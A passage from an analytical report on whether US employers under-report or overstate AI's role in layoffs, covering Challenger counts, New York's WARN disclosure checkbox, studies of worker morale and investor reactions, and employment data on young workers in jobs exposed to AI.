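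The result is odd if the aim is to find jobs that AI has taken over. The firm counts Visa's cuts, though Visa only expected AI to change the work, and leaves out the nurses' jobs, though software may already have been doing their work. The firm consistently goes by what the employer says, so an employer can keep its cuts out of the AI total by being vague about its software.

Employers seem to have been vague in this way much less often in 2026. The firm placed 20,219 cuts in the "possibly AI" category in 2025, but only 12 in 2026 through August, the same number as the Montefiore nurses. Another 1,353 cuts fell under technological updates involving automation.

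Part of the apparent growth in AI-attributed cuts may come from employers naming a technology they had previously only hinted at. The 142,393 cuts through November 2026 are 2.6 times the 54,836 explicitly attributed to AI in 2025. If every "possibly AI" cut in 2025 had really involved AI, the 2025 total would be 75,055, and the later figure would be 1.9 times that.

Andy Challenger had suspected that some companies were using "technological update" as a softer label for AI. If all the 2025 cuts under that label were due to AI, they would add more than a third to the year's AI total. By the summer of 2026, employers attributed so few cuts to technological updates that few AI cuts could have been hidden there. Employers reluctant to name AI would by then have been more likely to cite restructuring, where AI cuts are much harder to identify.

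### New York's checkbox

A *WARN notice* is the advance notice of a mass layoff or plant closure that the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act and similar state laws require from larger employers. The federal act applies to employers with at least 100 employees and requires 60 days' notice when a layoff affects at least 50 workers at one location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

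New York's law covers smaller layoffs and requires 90 days' notice. It applies to a layoff of 25 or more full-time employees if they make up at least a third of the staff at the site, and to any layoff of 250 or more (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*).

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed that New York employers disclose in WARN notices whether layoffs were related to their use of AI, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. She wanted the labor department to have data on how technology was affecting workers. The department added a mandatory checkbox in March 2025, but used the broader phrase "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks the box must also name the technology.

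HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reported on 11 February that more than 160 companies had filed notices since then and that none had ticked the box. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI tools. The National Law Review reported the same result in spring 2026, a little more than a year after the box appeared.

The broad wording makes this result more surprising. A company should tick the box if ordinary software or a new machine led to layoffs, even if no AI was involved. Companies were automating work long before chatbots, and it would be strange if automation had contributed to none of the layoffs at more than 160 companies. Some employers probably read the question narrowly or were reluctant to answer yes.

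But it is less certain that many of them were hiding AI-driven cuts. If technology had contributed to layoffs at 1 in 100 of the companies that filed, and 160 companies all answered honestly, there would be a 20% chance that none ticked the box. At 1 in 50, the chance would be 4%. At 1 in 20, roughly AI's share of announced job cuts in 2025, it would be less than 1 in 3,000.

The last figure, 5%, is a share of job cuts, not of companies. A few very large announcements made up much of the AI total in 2025, so the share of companies that cut jobs because of AI was probably smaller. The New York Fed's survey also suggests a smaller share, with only 1% of the region's service firms that used AI reporting such layoffs in 2025. The share would be higher among companies large enough to file a notice and already making layoffs, but no one knows by how much.

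### How both records could be accurate

The difference is partly due to timing. New York's known results mostly cover the months before March 2026, when AI first became the leading reason in the Challenger count. Employers attributed about 62,000 cuts to AI from January 2025 through January 2026, and about 135,000 in the next ten months. New York's results would be much more informative if they also covered the later period.

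The two sources also cover different companies, because New York's notices are limited to layoffs in that state, while the Challenger count includes announcements by employers across the country. In the first eight months of 2026, New York accounted for 31,935 announced cuts and California for 104,898. A California technology company that blames AI for a large layoff may have too few employees in New York to file a notice there.

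The dispute over the 12 nurses whose jobs Montefiore eliminated is the clearest case of possible substitution in the firm's July report. It took place in New York, the one state that had been asking employers about technology for more than a year. But the state's threshold for a mass layoff notice is 25 jobs, so eliminating 12 would not by itself require the hospital to answer the question.

A larger employer could also fall outside the rules by spreading out its layoffs. Suppose Harrow, the invented freight company, cut its 1,000 jobs at 50 offices, 20 at each. No office would reach the federal threshold of 50 or New York's of 25. The Challenger count would still include all 1,000 if Harrow announced them.

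The requirement to name a technology narrows the question further. Harrow could name the system that now reads its invoices. But no particular technology has taken over the 400 jobs it cut to pay for computing power, and the system meant to replace the 200 route planners may not exist yet. Harrow could reasonably defend leaving the box blank for these 600 jobs.

Amazon may have read the question this way. Its cuts fit reallocation better than substitution, and a company that cut jobs to free money for data centers could honestly believe that automation had not contributed. In that case, Munster could be right that AI drove the cuts, and Amazon could still have filled in the form correctly.

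Amazon's denial in October covered only the "vast majority" of the reductions, so technology may have contributed to the rest. This makes the blank box a little harder to defend, because the company should have ticked it on any New York notice where technology contributed to even a few of the layoffs. But there may have been no such layoffs, or they may all have been in other states.

Amazon was consistent in January. It did not mention AI in its explanation to staff, its 16,000 cuts cannot all be in that month's AI total, and it had not ticked the box on New York's form. It is therefore a poor example of a company that blames AI in public and denies it on an official form. To find one, researchers would have to match companies' announcements to their notices and look for employers that named AI in the announcement but left the box blank on the notice. That pattern would suggest AI washing,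 since investors and reporters pay more attention to an announcement than to a state form.

An employer could also give different reasons in an announcement and a legal notice because the two cover different groups of workers. The announcement may cover thousands of jobs around the world, while the notice covers 30 people at one office. AI may have contributed to the wider layoff without affecting those 30.

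### Why an employer might avoid ticking the box

Companies have a reason to be careful on official forms, but not necessarily to be accurate. A company's lawyers may worry that a statement about AI will come up later in a lawsuit or union dispute. A press release carries some of the same risk, but the company can hope to gain something from it, whereas it gains nothing from ticking a box in a state filing.

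Montefiore had a practical reason to avoid calling the technology AI. If AI was replacing nurses, the hospital's new contract would require it to meet union leaders, and the union had already filed a grievance. Calling a technology AI rather than software can therefore create an obligation, but this does not prove that the hospital was hiding anything.

It would also be hard to prove that an employer had answered wrongly. Layoffs usually have several causes, and the company knows much more about its decision than the state does. If Harrow left the box blank, an official would have to show that the invoice system contributed to the clerks' dismissal, while Harrow could cite the customer it lost. A penalty for false answers would do little unless someone could obtain the company's internal plans.

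Andy Challenger said in the July report that companies would be "even more careful" in their public announcements as disclosure rules took shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. An employer that names AI in a press release but not on a disclosure form may have to explain the difference, and the easiest way to avoid this is to leave AI out of both.

There is little sign of such a retreat so far. Connecticut began asking employers about AI in October 2026, and California's governor signed a new disclosure law on September 30. AI-attributed cuts were very low in October but jumped to 20,992 in November. Two months are too few to judge the effect, particularly when one company can change the total so much. Connecticut's question also did not affect most employers, and California's law had not yet taken effect.

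If disclosure rules do make executives quieter, companies will understate AI's role in job cuts to protect themselves, rather than out of the concern for morale that Munster proposed. A company following its lawyers' advice might stay silent even if its staff wanted to hear the truth.

### How the wording of the question changes the count

States describe the link between AI and layoffs differently. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has asked employers whether their layoffs are "related to" AI. California's new law, SB 951, takes effect in July 2027 and uses a causal test that legislators changed while drafting the bill.

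Sources describe even New York's existing question differently. According to the National Law Review, employers must say whether technology "contributed to" the layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin write that the question is whether job losses are "related to" technology, and HR Grapevine writes that it is whether technology is the reason for the layoffs. A company could honestly answer each version differently.

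Harrow's 1,000 job cuts show how much such choices matter. Suppose Harrow also used an AI tool to decide which 100 people would leave after the company lost its large customer.

| Test for each job | Clerks | Jobs cut to fund AI | Route planners | Jobs lost with the customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layoff is related to AI | 300 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harrow would have kept the job without AI | 300 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 900 |
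| AI does the work or managers expect it to | 300 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 500 |
| AI already does the work | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The first row uses a broad reading of "related to", the words in Connecticut's question. AI did not cause the 100 cuts that followed the loss of the customer, but they count as related to AI under this reading because it helped choose who would go. Harrow's lawyers could argue that the phrase was not meant to cover such cuts. Without a definition, two companies with identical layoffs could answer differently.

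The other three rows all test whether AI caused the cuts, but their totals range from 300 to 900. The widest test matches the definition of an AI-driven cut, while the narrowest counts only jobs whose work AI has already taken over. A law that requires employers to report whether AI caused a layoff therefore also has to define what counts as a cause.

Asking for the main cause would change the result again. If Harrow considered the layoff as a whole and counted only work that AI already does, it could say AI was not the main cause, because 700 of the 1,000 jobs were cut for other reasons. If it also counted jobs cut to fund AI or in anticipation of it, AI would be the main cause.

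A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how many jobs were cut because of AI. If all of Harrow's cuts were at one site in New York, the clerks alone would be enough for it to tick the box. Counting every job in the notice as AI-related would then give 1,000, more than three times the number whose work AI had taken over. If the clerks worked elsewhere and Harrow left the box blank, the count would be zero, even though Harrow cut 600 other jobs because of AI.

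The Challenger count is also all-or-nothing, and the same layoff could be counted differently depending on how Harrow explained it. If Harrow said it was reorganizing around AI, Challenger could attribute all 1,000 cuts to AI. If Harrow mentioned only restructuring, Challenger would attribute none to AI. If Harrow blamed new technology and only hinted at AI, all 1,000 would fall under "possibly AI".

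A better form would have employers report separately how many jobs AI now does, how many they cut to pay for AI, and how many they cut because they expect AI to do the work later. It would also cover jobs left unfilled. The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would collect some of this information. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Department of Labor on AI-related layoffs, and on hiring, retraining and positions they decide not to fill.

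Employers would still supply these numbers and could misjudge or misstate them. But a company could no longer avoid the subject by choosing a convenient definition of "AI-driven". Amazon, for example, would have to say separately whether AI had taken over any of the work and whether the company had cut jobs to pay for data centers.

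## How employees, the public and investors react when AI is named

Munster thought executives avoided naming AI because it would harm "the mindset of remaining employees". That would be a good reason only if naming AI did more harm than the layoffs alone. Researchers have studied for decades how layoffs affect the employees who stay, but they have hardly begun to study the effect of blaming AI.

### What layoffs do to the people who stay

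Some of the clearest evidence comes from a temporary call center in Germany. For *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity* (2017), Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues hired 195 people to conduct a telephone survey in two shifts, a week apart. They paid everyone at the start of each shift and made clear that there would be no further work, so those who stayed had no reason to worry about their own jobs.

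Between the shifts, the researchers dismissed about a fifth of the workers in two groups and nobody in a third. In one of the groups with layoffs, a note on each remaining worker's desk said only that there were 20% fewer staff for "organizational reasons". In the other, the note added that the employer had laid off colleagues to reduce costs and had chosen them at random.

All three groups made fewer calls in the second shift. Calls fell by about 8% among workers who had not heard of any layoffs and by 19% among those who had. The researchers estimated that the layoff message itself reduced calls by about 12%. Workers who read it started about 8 minutes later and stopped about 12 minutes earlier. They also persuaded only 15% of the people who answered to complete an interview, compared with 20% in the group with the vaguer note.

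The vaguer note did no measurable harm, but this is weak support for silence because the note hid the layoffs themselves, which a company cutting thousands of jobs can't do. The experiment also can't show how much the stated reason mattered, because the fuller note revealed the layoffs, the wish to save money and the random selection all at once.

The researchers concluded that workers had reacted to unfair treatment of their colleagues, because those who read about the layoffs thought no worse of the managers' competence. The published version, *Measuring the Indirect Effects of Adverse Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity* (Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues, 2020), more cautiously called the evidence for this "suggestive". The researchers also asked 43 personnel managers at German companies to predict the result, and their average prediction was very accurate. Munster's claim requires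 executives to expect such reactions, as these managers did.

Employees in an ordinary company also worry about their own future. *Downsizing Effects on Survivors* (Maertz, Wiley and colleagues, 2010) compared survey answers from 13,683 US employees, some at companies that had cut jobs in the past year. Those at companies that had made layoffs rated their job security about half a point lower on a five-point scale, a moderately large difference of about half a standard deviation. They also felt less attached to the company and were more inclined to leave, but most of these differences were a quarter of a standard deviation or less.

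Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs*, found that companies that cut jobs later had more resignations, though the increase was smaller if they had procedures that employees considered fair. Cutting 1% of the workforce led to a 31% increase in resignations the next year, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company*. The increase is relative, so a company that normally loses 10% of its staff to resignations would lose about 13%. Companies in trouble are more likely to cut jobs, and their employees have other reasons to leave.

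### Why the explanation matters

People who think a layoff was fair remain more committed to their employer. *Survivors and Victims* (van Dierendonck and Belschak-Jacobs, 2012) combined 37 samples totalling 11,256 people and found this link among people who stayed and people who lost their jobs. Fairness mattered more when a company cut jobs to increase profit than when it had little economic choice. Amazon cut jobs while its profits were rising, so its explanation should have mattered a good deal to the people who stayed.

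*To justify or excuse* (2003) combined 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affect how fair people consider a decision and how they respond to it. Managers can offer an excuse, saying that circumstances forced them to act, or a justification, accepting responsibility and arguing that the decision was right. PLANSPONSOR reported that excuses generally worked better, but only if people believed them.

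A company can cite AI as either an excuse or a justification for job cuts. Harrow, the invented freight company, would be offering an excuse if it said it had to use AI because its rivals would otherwise drive it out of business, and a justification if it said AI lets a smaller staff do better work. Dorsey's letter to Block's shareholders was mostly a justification, which, according to this research, is less effective than an excuse.

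Naming AI as the reason for layoffs also suggests that more cuts are coming. If Harrow tells its staff that 100 colleagues left because the company lost a customer, they may think the danger has passed. But if it says AI now reads the invoices, payroll staff can guess that they might be next. Since layoffs affect people's sense of job security most, this is probably the main way that naming AI could make things worse.

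The survey by Maertz and colleagues suggests that this fear is not inevitable. Employees whose companies had only outsourced work to other domestic firms felt as secure as those whose companies had cut no jobs. Replacing employees with AI also moves work elsewhere, but a contractor takes over particular tasks, while employees may expect AI to keep taking over more.

### Experiments that change the stated reason

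No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested how employees react when a layoff is attributed to AI. Such a test would show them the same announcement in two versions, one attributing the cuts to AI and the other to weak demand, and then measure their trust, effort and plans to leave. The closest studies concern customers, or people who imagine losing their own jobs.

*Collective Layoffs and Offshoring* (Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues, 2025) compared consumers' reactions to layoffs due to offshoring with their reactions to layoffs for other reasons, such as automation. Consumers reacted worst to offshoring, both in nine experiments with 5,568 participants and in 29,045 comments from an online community. Consumers see automating a plant as "inevitable, or at least excusable", according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Outsourcing vs. Offshoring*.

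This finding counts slightly against the idea that naming a machine is the worst thing a company can do. But customers can excuse automation more easily than employees, because the customers' own jobs are not at risk. The study also does not show that people prefer automation to weak demand as a reason for job cuts, which is the choice facing an executive who might hide AI's role.

*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) reports an experiment in which 401 people judged companies that overstated or understated their use of AI, though not in the context of layoffs. Participants made harsher moral judgments of companies that falsely denied using AI than of those that denied it truthfully. Overstating AI use had very different effects from understating it. If employees react as these consumers did, an executive who hides AI's role in job cuts to protect morale risks a worse reaction when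 the truth comes out.

A third set of experiments does compare AI with another cause of job loss. About 850 participants imagined losing their jobs either to AI and robots or to other people, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs*. Those who imagined being replaced by machines were drawn to status symbols, and the others to charitable giving. This suggests that people experience the two kinds of loss differently, but the experiments did not measure trust in an employer.

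### What employees think of AI layoffs

The best indirect evidence comes from employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. Ma and his colleagues analyzed millions of them and found that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after their companies announced layoffs due to AI. The most critical comments were about job security.

This supports Munster, with two reservations. The researchers measured how employees felt about AI, not about their employer. Ma also did not report what happens after layoffs that companies explain in other ways. Comments about AI might become more negative after any large layoff, because worried employees look for threats.

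Ma also found that companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive, and concluded that hostility to AI lowers productivity. It is also plausible that the causation runs the other way, because employees may like AI more at companies where it works well.

A quarter of the Glassdoor reviews that listed AI among a workplace's drawbacks also mentioned layoffs, and fear of replacement was the most common complaint, at 20% of critical comments, according to HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Cai's *Mixed Signals* linked generative AI to greater concern about job security and worse ratings of chief executives. AI may therefore hurt morale even at companies that have never blamed it for a layoff.

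Employees also object when leaders exaggerate their companies' use of AI. According to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), 27.5% of reviews that mentioned AI were negative at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than the company used it. The figure was 7.2% at companies that did more with AI than they said.

Many employees don't believe that AI is the reason for layoffs. In a February 2026 survey by INTOO, which sells support for dismissed workers, 69% agreed that "AI layoffs" were just an excuse for cost-cutting, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *69% of Employees Think ‘AI Layoffs’ Are Just an Excuse*. About half would trust employees' social media posts over a chief executive's announcement. The 69% may be too high, because people tend to agree with survey statements. Even so, an executive who names AI risks frightening employees who believe it and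 losing the trust of those who don't.

Some laid-off workers suspect AI even when their employer doesn't mention it. In an August 2026 Resume Genius survey of laid-off workers, 22% said their employer had told them that automation replaced them, and another 31% suspected AI without confirmation. So 40% of those who had not been told this suspected it anyway. Their former colleagues may well have suspected it too.

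But when Gallup asked laid-off workers in early 2026 to give the primary cause in their own words, only 1% named AI. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Resume Genius asked specifically about AI and did so months later, when more employers were naming it.

### What the public expects

Employees hear about AI and jobs long before their own company announces anything. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 US adults in August 2026, 61% expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, and 21% expected more. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, 73% of those under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades. Axios reported both results. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Ma cited, about half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work.

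Most people in these polls already believe something like the idea that AI threatens their jobs, so a chief executive is less likely to be able to protect employees from it. The polls don't measure reactions to a particular layoff announcement, though, and one that names AI could still turn employees' general worry about AI into worry about their own jobs.

### Whether fear makes people learn AI

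Brady suggested that executives might want to provoke this worry. Linking AI to job cuts, she wrote, "is code for telling everyone to learn it." The same newsletter mentioned Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, who laid off almost 80% of his employees because they would not adopt AI and told Fortune he would do it again.

Employees have some reason to use AI more. US technology workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more often, according to CXM's *What the Gallup AI Layoff Gap Means for the Employees Who Stay*. This doesn't prove that using AI protects workers from layoffs, because people who rarely use it may work in teams that were more likely to face cuts anyway.

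Ma's findings suggest that the threat can backfire, since employees become more hostile to AI after such layoffs. But employees can resent a tool and still learn it out of fear, so negative reviews don't show that they used it less. Testing Brady's claim would require records of how much employees used AI before and after an announcement.

### How investors react

Researchers measure investors' reactions with an *event study*, which separates a share's movement from that of the market. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard calculation:

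abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual daily return when the market does not move. Researchers estimate both from about a year of earlier trading. Suppose Harrow's β is 1.5 and its α is zero. If the market rises 2% on the day Harrow announces its job cuts, Harrow's shares should rise 3%. If they rise 8%, the abnormal return is 5%.

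The calculation removes the effect of the market's movement but not the effect of other news about the company. If Harrow also reports unexpectedly high profits that day, nobody can tell how much of the 5% came from the layoffs. Averaging over many announcements helps, because unrelated good and bad news should partly cancel out. It helps less if companies regularly announce layoffs together with their earnings.

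Brady used the delivery company UPS to show that AI can excite investors. Its shares rose 8% on the day its chief executive, Carol Tomé, announced that it had cut 48,000 jobs. But UPS also published its quarterly results that day, and in the remark Brady quoted, Tomé spoke of "the most significant strategic shift" in the company's history without mentioning AI.

Block's shares jumped after it announced a job cut in February 2026 and, unlike UPS, clearly named AI. But Block also published its results and forecast higher gross profit that day, and the cut itself was likely to produce large savings. Shareholders would benefit from those savings whether Dorsey blamed AI or overhiring, so even without the other news, the jump would show only that investors liked the cut.

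Share price changes measured over longer periods reflect even more news. Amazon announced its second round of cuts in late January 2026. In early February it said it expected to spend about $200 billion that year on data centers and other investments, far more than Wall Street had expected, and its shares initially sank, according to Fortune's *AI washing and forever layoffs* (2026). The change in Amazon's share price from before the layoffs to two weeks later would therefore reflect both the cuts and the spending plan.

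CNBC's comparison of 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI has the same problem. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Nike was down about 35% and Salesforce about 32%. The comparison doesn't adjust for the market. If each share had an even chance of falling, at least 13 of the 23 would fall about a third of the time.

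Ma's research is more informative because it covers many announcements. Investors evidently don't reliably reward companies for announcing AI layoffs. The average share return after these announcements was close to zero, and the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half the cases. Ma named Block as one of the exceptions.

But Ma gave no comparison with layoffs that companies explained in other ways, which is needed to measure the effect of naming AI. An average of zero would mean that naming AI helped if shares typically fell 1% after other layoffs, or hurt if they typically rose 1%.

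### Advice to executives

The evidence suggests that there is less conflict between investors and employees than communications advisers think. Naming AI probably upsets some employees, and the average gain in share price is about zero. An executive who knew this would have little reason to mention AI, though one who remembered only the jump in Block's share price might take the risk.

One piece of advice is to discuss AI well before any layoffs. Kelsie Gwin, a former chief of staff to a Fortune 500 chief executive, told Axios that employees should get a chance to adapt "before the email goes out". This fits the research on fairness, since people who have had time to learn new skills have less reason to feel deceived. But early discussion also worries staff sooner, including some who would never have lost their jobs.

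People Managing People advises leaders to admit budget limits openly instead of blaming AI. Chuck Gose, an internal communications strategist, similarly warned against exaggeration, telling Axios that employees "have always punished undelivered hype and broken promises". Both warnings concern AI washing. They are less useful to an employer whose AI really does the work, because the honest explanation is still frightening.

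### Other reasons to keep quiet

One alternative to Munster's explanation is that executives fear how customers will react. Landsman and Stremersch (2020), in *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs*, studied 205 layoff announcements in the car industry. Afterward, the companies sold fewer cars, their advertising had less effect, and their customers became more sensitive to price. But this is a reason to fear any large layoff, whether or not AI is named, and the experiments on offshoring suggest customers judge automation less harshly than some other causes.

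Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the software company Onwards HR, warned that attributing a layoff to AI carries "real reputational risk" because the explanation becomes public along with the WARN notice (Onwards HR, *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). A written statement about AI can also create obligations to a union, as the dispute over nurses' jobs at Montefiore showed.

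Politics can encourage either silence or AI washing. Public anxiety gives politicians a reason to criticize companies that replace people with machines. But Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Fortune that blaming AI lets companies avoid telling investors about trouble with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy.

Executives may also not know how much AI contributed, in which case a vague answer may be the most accurate one available.

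These motives would lead executives to behave differently:

| Motive | Expected behavior | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Morale | More guarded with staff than with investors | Amazon told both much the same, and Block named AI to both |
| Legal risk | More guarded in formal documents | Block left AI out of its restructuring item, and none of the 160 companies ticked New York's box |
| Customers | Consumer brands more guarded than other companies | Procter & Gamble tied planned cuts to automation |
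| Politics | More guarded as public concern grows | Employers named AI much more often in 2026 than in 2025 |
| Uncertainty | Vague in private as well | One executive at the New York dinner found AI's effect "too early to quantify" |

The evidence for every motive is weak, and most of it has other explanations. Amazon's consistent message, for example, doesn't rule out concern for morale, because staff also hear what executives tell investors.

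Still, the risk to morale does not by itself explain why some executives avoid naming AI, since many employers named it despite that risk. In the month of Munster's post, for example, the chemicals maker Dow announced plans to cut about 4,500 jobs and was among the companies outside technology that pointed to AI, according to Arab Times (2026).

Munster's own example also fits poorly. Layoffs do the most harm to people's sense of job security, so an executive trying to protect remaining employees would be especially careful about predicting further job losses. Jassy predicted them in his June 2025 email to Amazon's staff.

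## Whether employment and productivity data show that AI caused the cuts

Executives can hide AI-driven job cuts only if such cuts happened. Layoff announcements, employer surveys and state forms all depend on what employers say, while payroll records and government household surveys track who has a job independently of executives' explanations.

### Comparing jobs by their exposure to AI

Most researchers compare employment in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. An occupation is highly exposed if AI could do many of its tasks or speed them up. At Harrow, the invented freight company, the clerks who process invoices are highly exposed and the people who load trucks are not. A weak economy should hurt both groups. If only the clerks lose jobs, both at Harrow and at other companies, AI becomes a more likely cause.

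Researchers measure exposure to AI in two main ways. One is to rate how well a language model could do each task on a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. The other is to look at what people use AI for. Anthropic's index matches requests to its model Claude with the same list of tasks, and separates requests in which AI does the task from those in which it helps the user do it.

Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI works best for detecting substitution, where AI takes over the work. It can miss reallocation, where a company cuts jobs to pay for AI, which is the explanation that best fits Amazon's cuts. The 400 jobs Harrow cut to pay for computing power could have been in any department. If Harrow had cut truck loaders to buy chips, employment would have fallen in the less exposed group, making AI look harmless.

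### Little sign of AI in total employment

The Yale Budget Lab looked for disruption across the US economy by tracking how quickly the mix of occupations was changing and how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. The mix had changed since ChatGPT came out in 2022, but not fast enough to suggest a massive shift, and these workers were not staying unemployed longer than before, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. The lab called worry about AI's current effect on jobs "largely speculative".

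The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two other national studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, that also found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Employment in that sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

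Rogelberg wrote on 2 February, days after Amazon announced its second round of cuts, that the Yale report lent some support to Amazon's claim that AI was not the cause. That support is very weak, because the lab looked for changes across the entire workforce and Amazon had cut only about 30,000 jobs.

Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, linked its findings to AI washing. She told Fortune that a chief executive who has managed badly won't admit it, but will say something like "The world is changing quickly, and we're going to rightsize the company". Beth Galetti had used the phrase "the world is changing quickly" in Amazon's October note. Gimbel's explanation is plausible, but her lab's data on jobs and unemployment don't show executives' motives.

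### How many AI-driven cuts could stay hidden

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that employers laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or about 12,900 a month. Assuming total layoffs stayed at the 2025 rate, that is less than 1% of them. Even in May, the peak month, the 38,579 cuts attributed to AI equaled only 2.3% of a typical month's layoffs.

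The effect on unemployment also depends on how long people take to find new work:

rise in the unemployment rate = extra cuts per month × months out of work ÷ labor force

If people who lose their jobs are out of work for four months on average, the cuts that employers attributed to AI would keep about 52,000 people unemployed at any time. In a labor force of about 170 million, that would add 0.03 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

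| AI-driven cuts | Per month | Share of all layoffs | Added to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as employers attributed to AI | 12,900 | 0.8% | 0.03 points |
| Three times as many | 38,800 | 2.3% | 0.09 points |
| Ten times as many | 129,400 | 7.6% | 0.30 points |

In the second row, employers have hidden about 285,000 AI-driven cuts in eleven months, twice as many as they admitted. Unemployment would still be less than a tenth of a point higher. The Bureau rounds the published rate to a tenth of a point, and the rate often moves by that much for other reasons. If employers hid nine out of ten AI-driven cuts, as in the last row, the rate would be only 0.3 points higher, which economists could easily mistake for a slightly weaker economy.

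If people needed eight months instead of four, each figure in the last column would double. The calculation ignores any jobs that AI creates elsewhere, which would make hidden cuts even harder to see.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse". The calculation supports that, but it does not rule out either the under-attribution Munster alleged or AI washing. The national figures would look the same if all 142,393 AI-attributed cuts had some other cause.

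### The 19% gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much larger difference among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The researchers say that employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

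The gap is compatible with the steady national figures because it affects few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference between the two groups, the missing jobs would be at most 1.2% of employment in the sample.

Several findings point to AI as a cause. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it as an aid. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology companies and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

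Education is the most serious rival explanation to AI. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. The smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect if graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but the larger one is better if they are struggling because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The data can't show which is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth employs many graduates.

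The pandemic also complicates the timing. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020, then declined relative to other jobs before ChatGPT was released. But by November 2022 they were back at about their earlier relative position, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

The payroll sample also overstates the gap for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the fifths most and least exposed to AI was 13 points in the sample but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources nearly matched in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The finding is therefore more reliable for office work like that in the Amazon dispute than for the whole economy.

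Other researchers disagree about how much of the gap AI explains. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which AI's apparent effect becomes much weaker after accounting for remote work. It also cites two other studies that found no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce the remote-work result with their payroll data. They describe their own findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

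### France and Canada

The Banque de France published similar findings for France on 8 October 2026. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022 companies in France have reduced permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But fewer contracts have ended too, and companies that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. French law makes it costly to dismiss permanent staff, so an employer that needed fewer people for any reason would probably cut hiring first.

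In November, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). That suggests a general hiring slump, though AI could still have made it somewhat worse in exposed jobs.

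*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. The study could not separate the effect of AI from the effects of the post-pandemic adjustment, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

The French and Canadian results make it harder to treat the 19% gap as a measure of AI's effect on young people's jobs everywhere. They do not refute the American result, because employers in the three countries faced different economic conditions and labor laws, and the effect may be larger in the United States.

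### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

In the American data, the gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young workers quit or lost their jobs had fallen in both the most and least exposed occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed. The Bank of Canada found a similar pattern across workers of all ages. Unemployment risk had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because unemployed people found it harder to get a job, while the rate at which people lost or left jobs stayed about the same as in other occupations.

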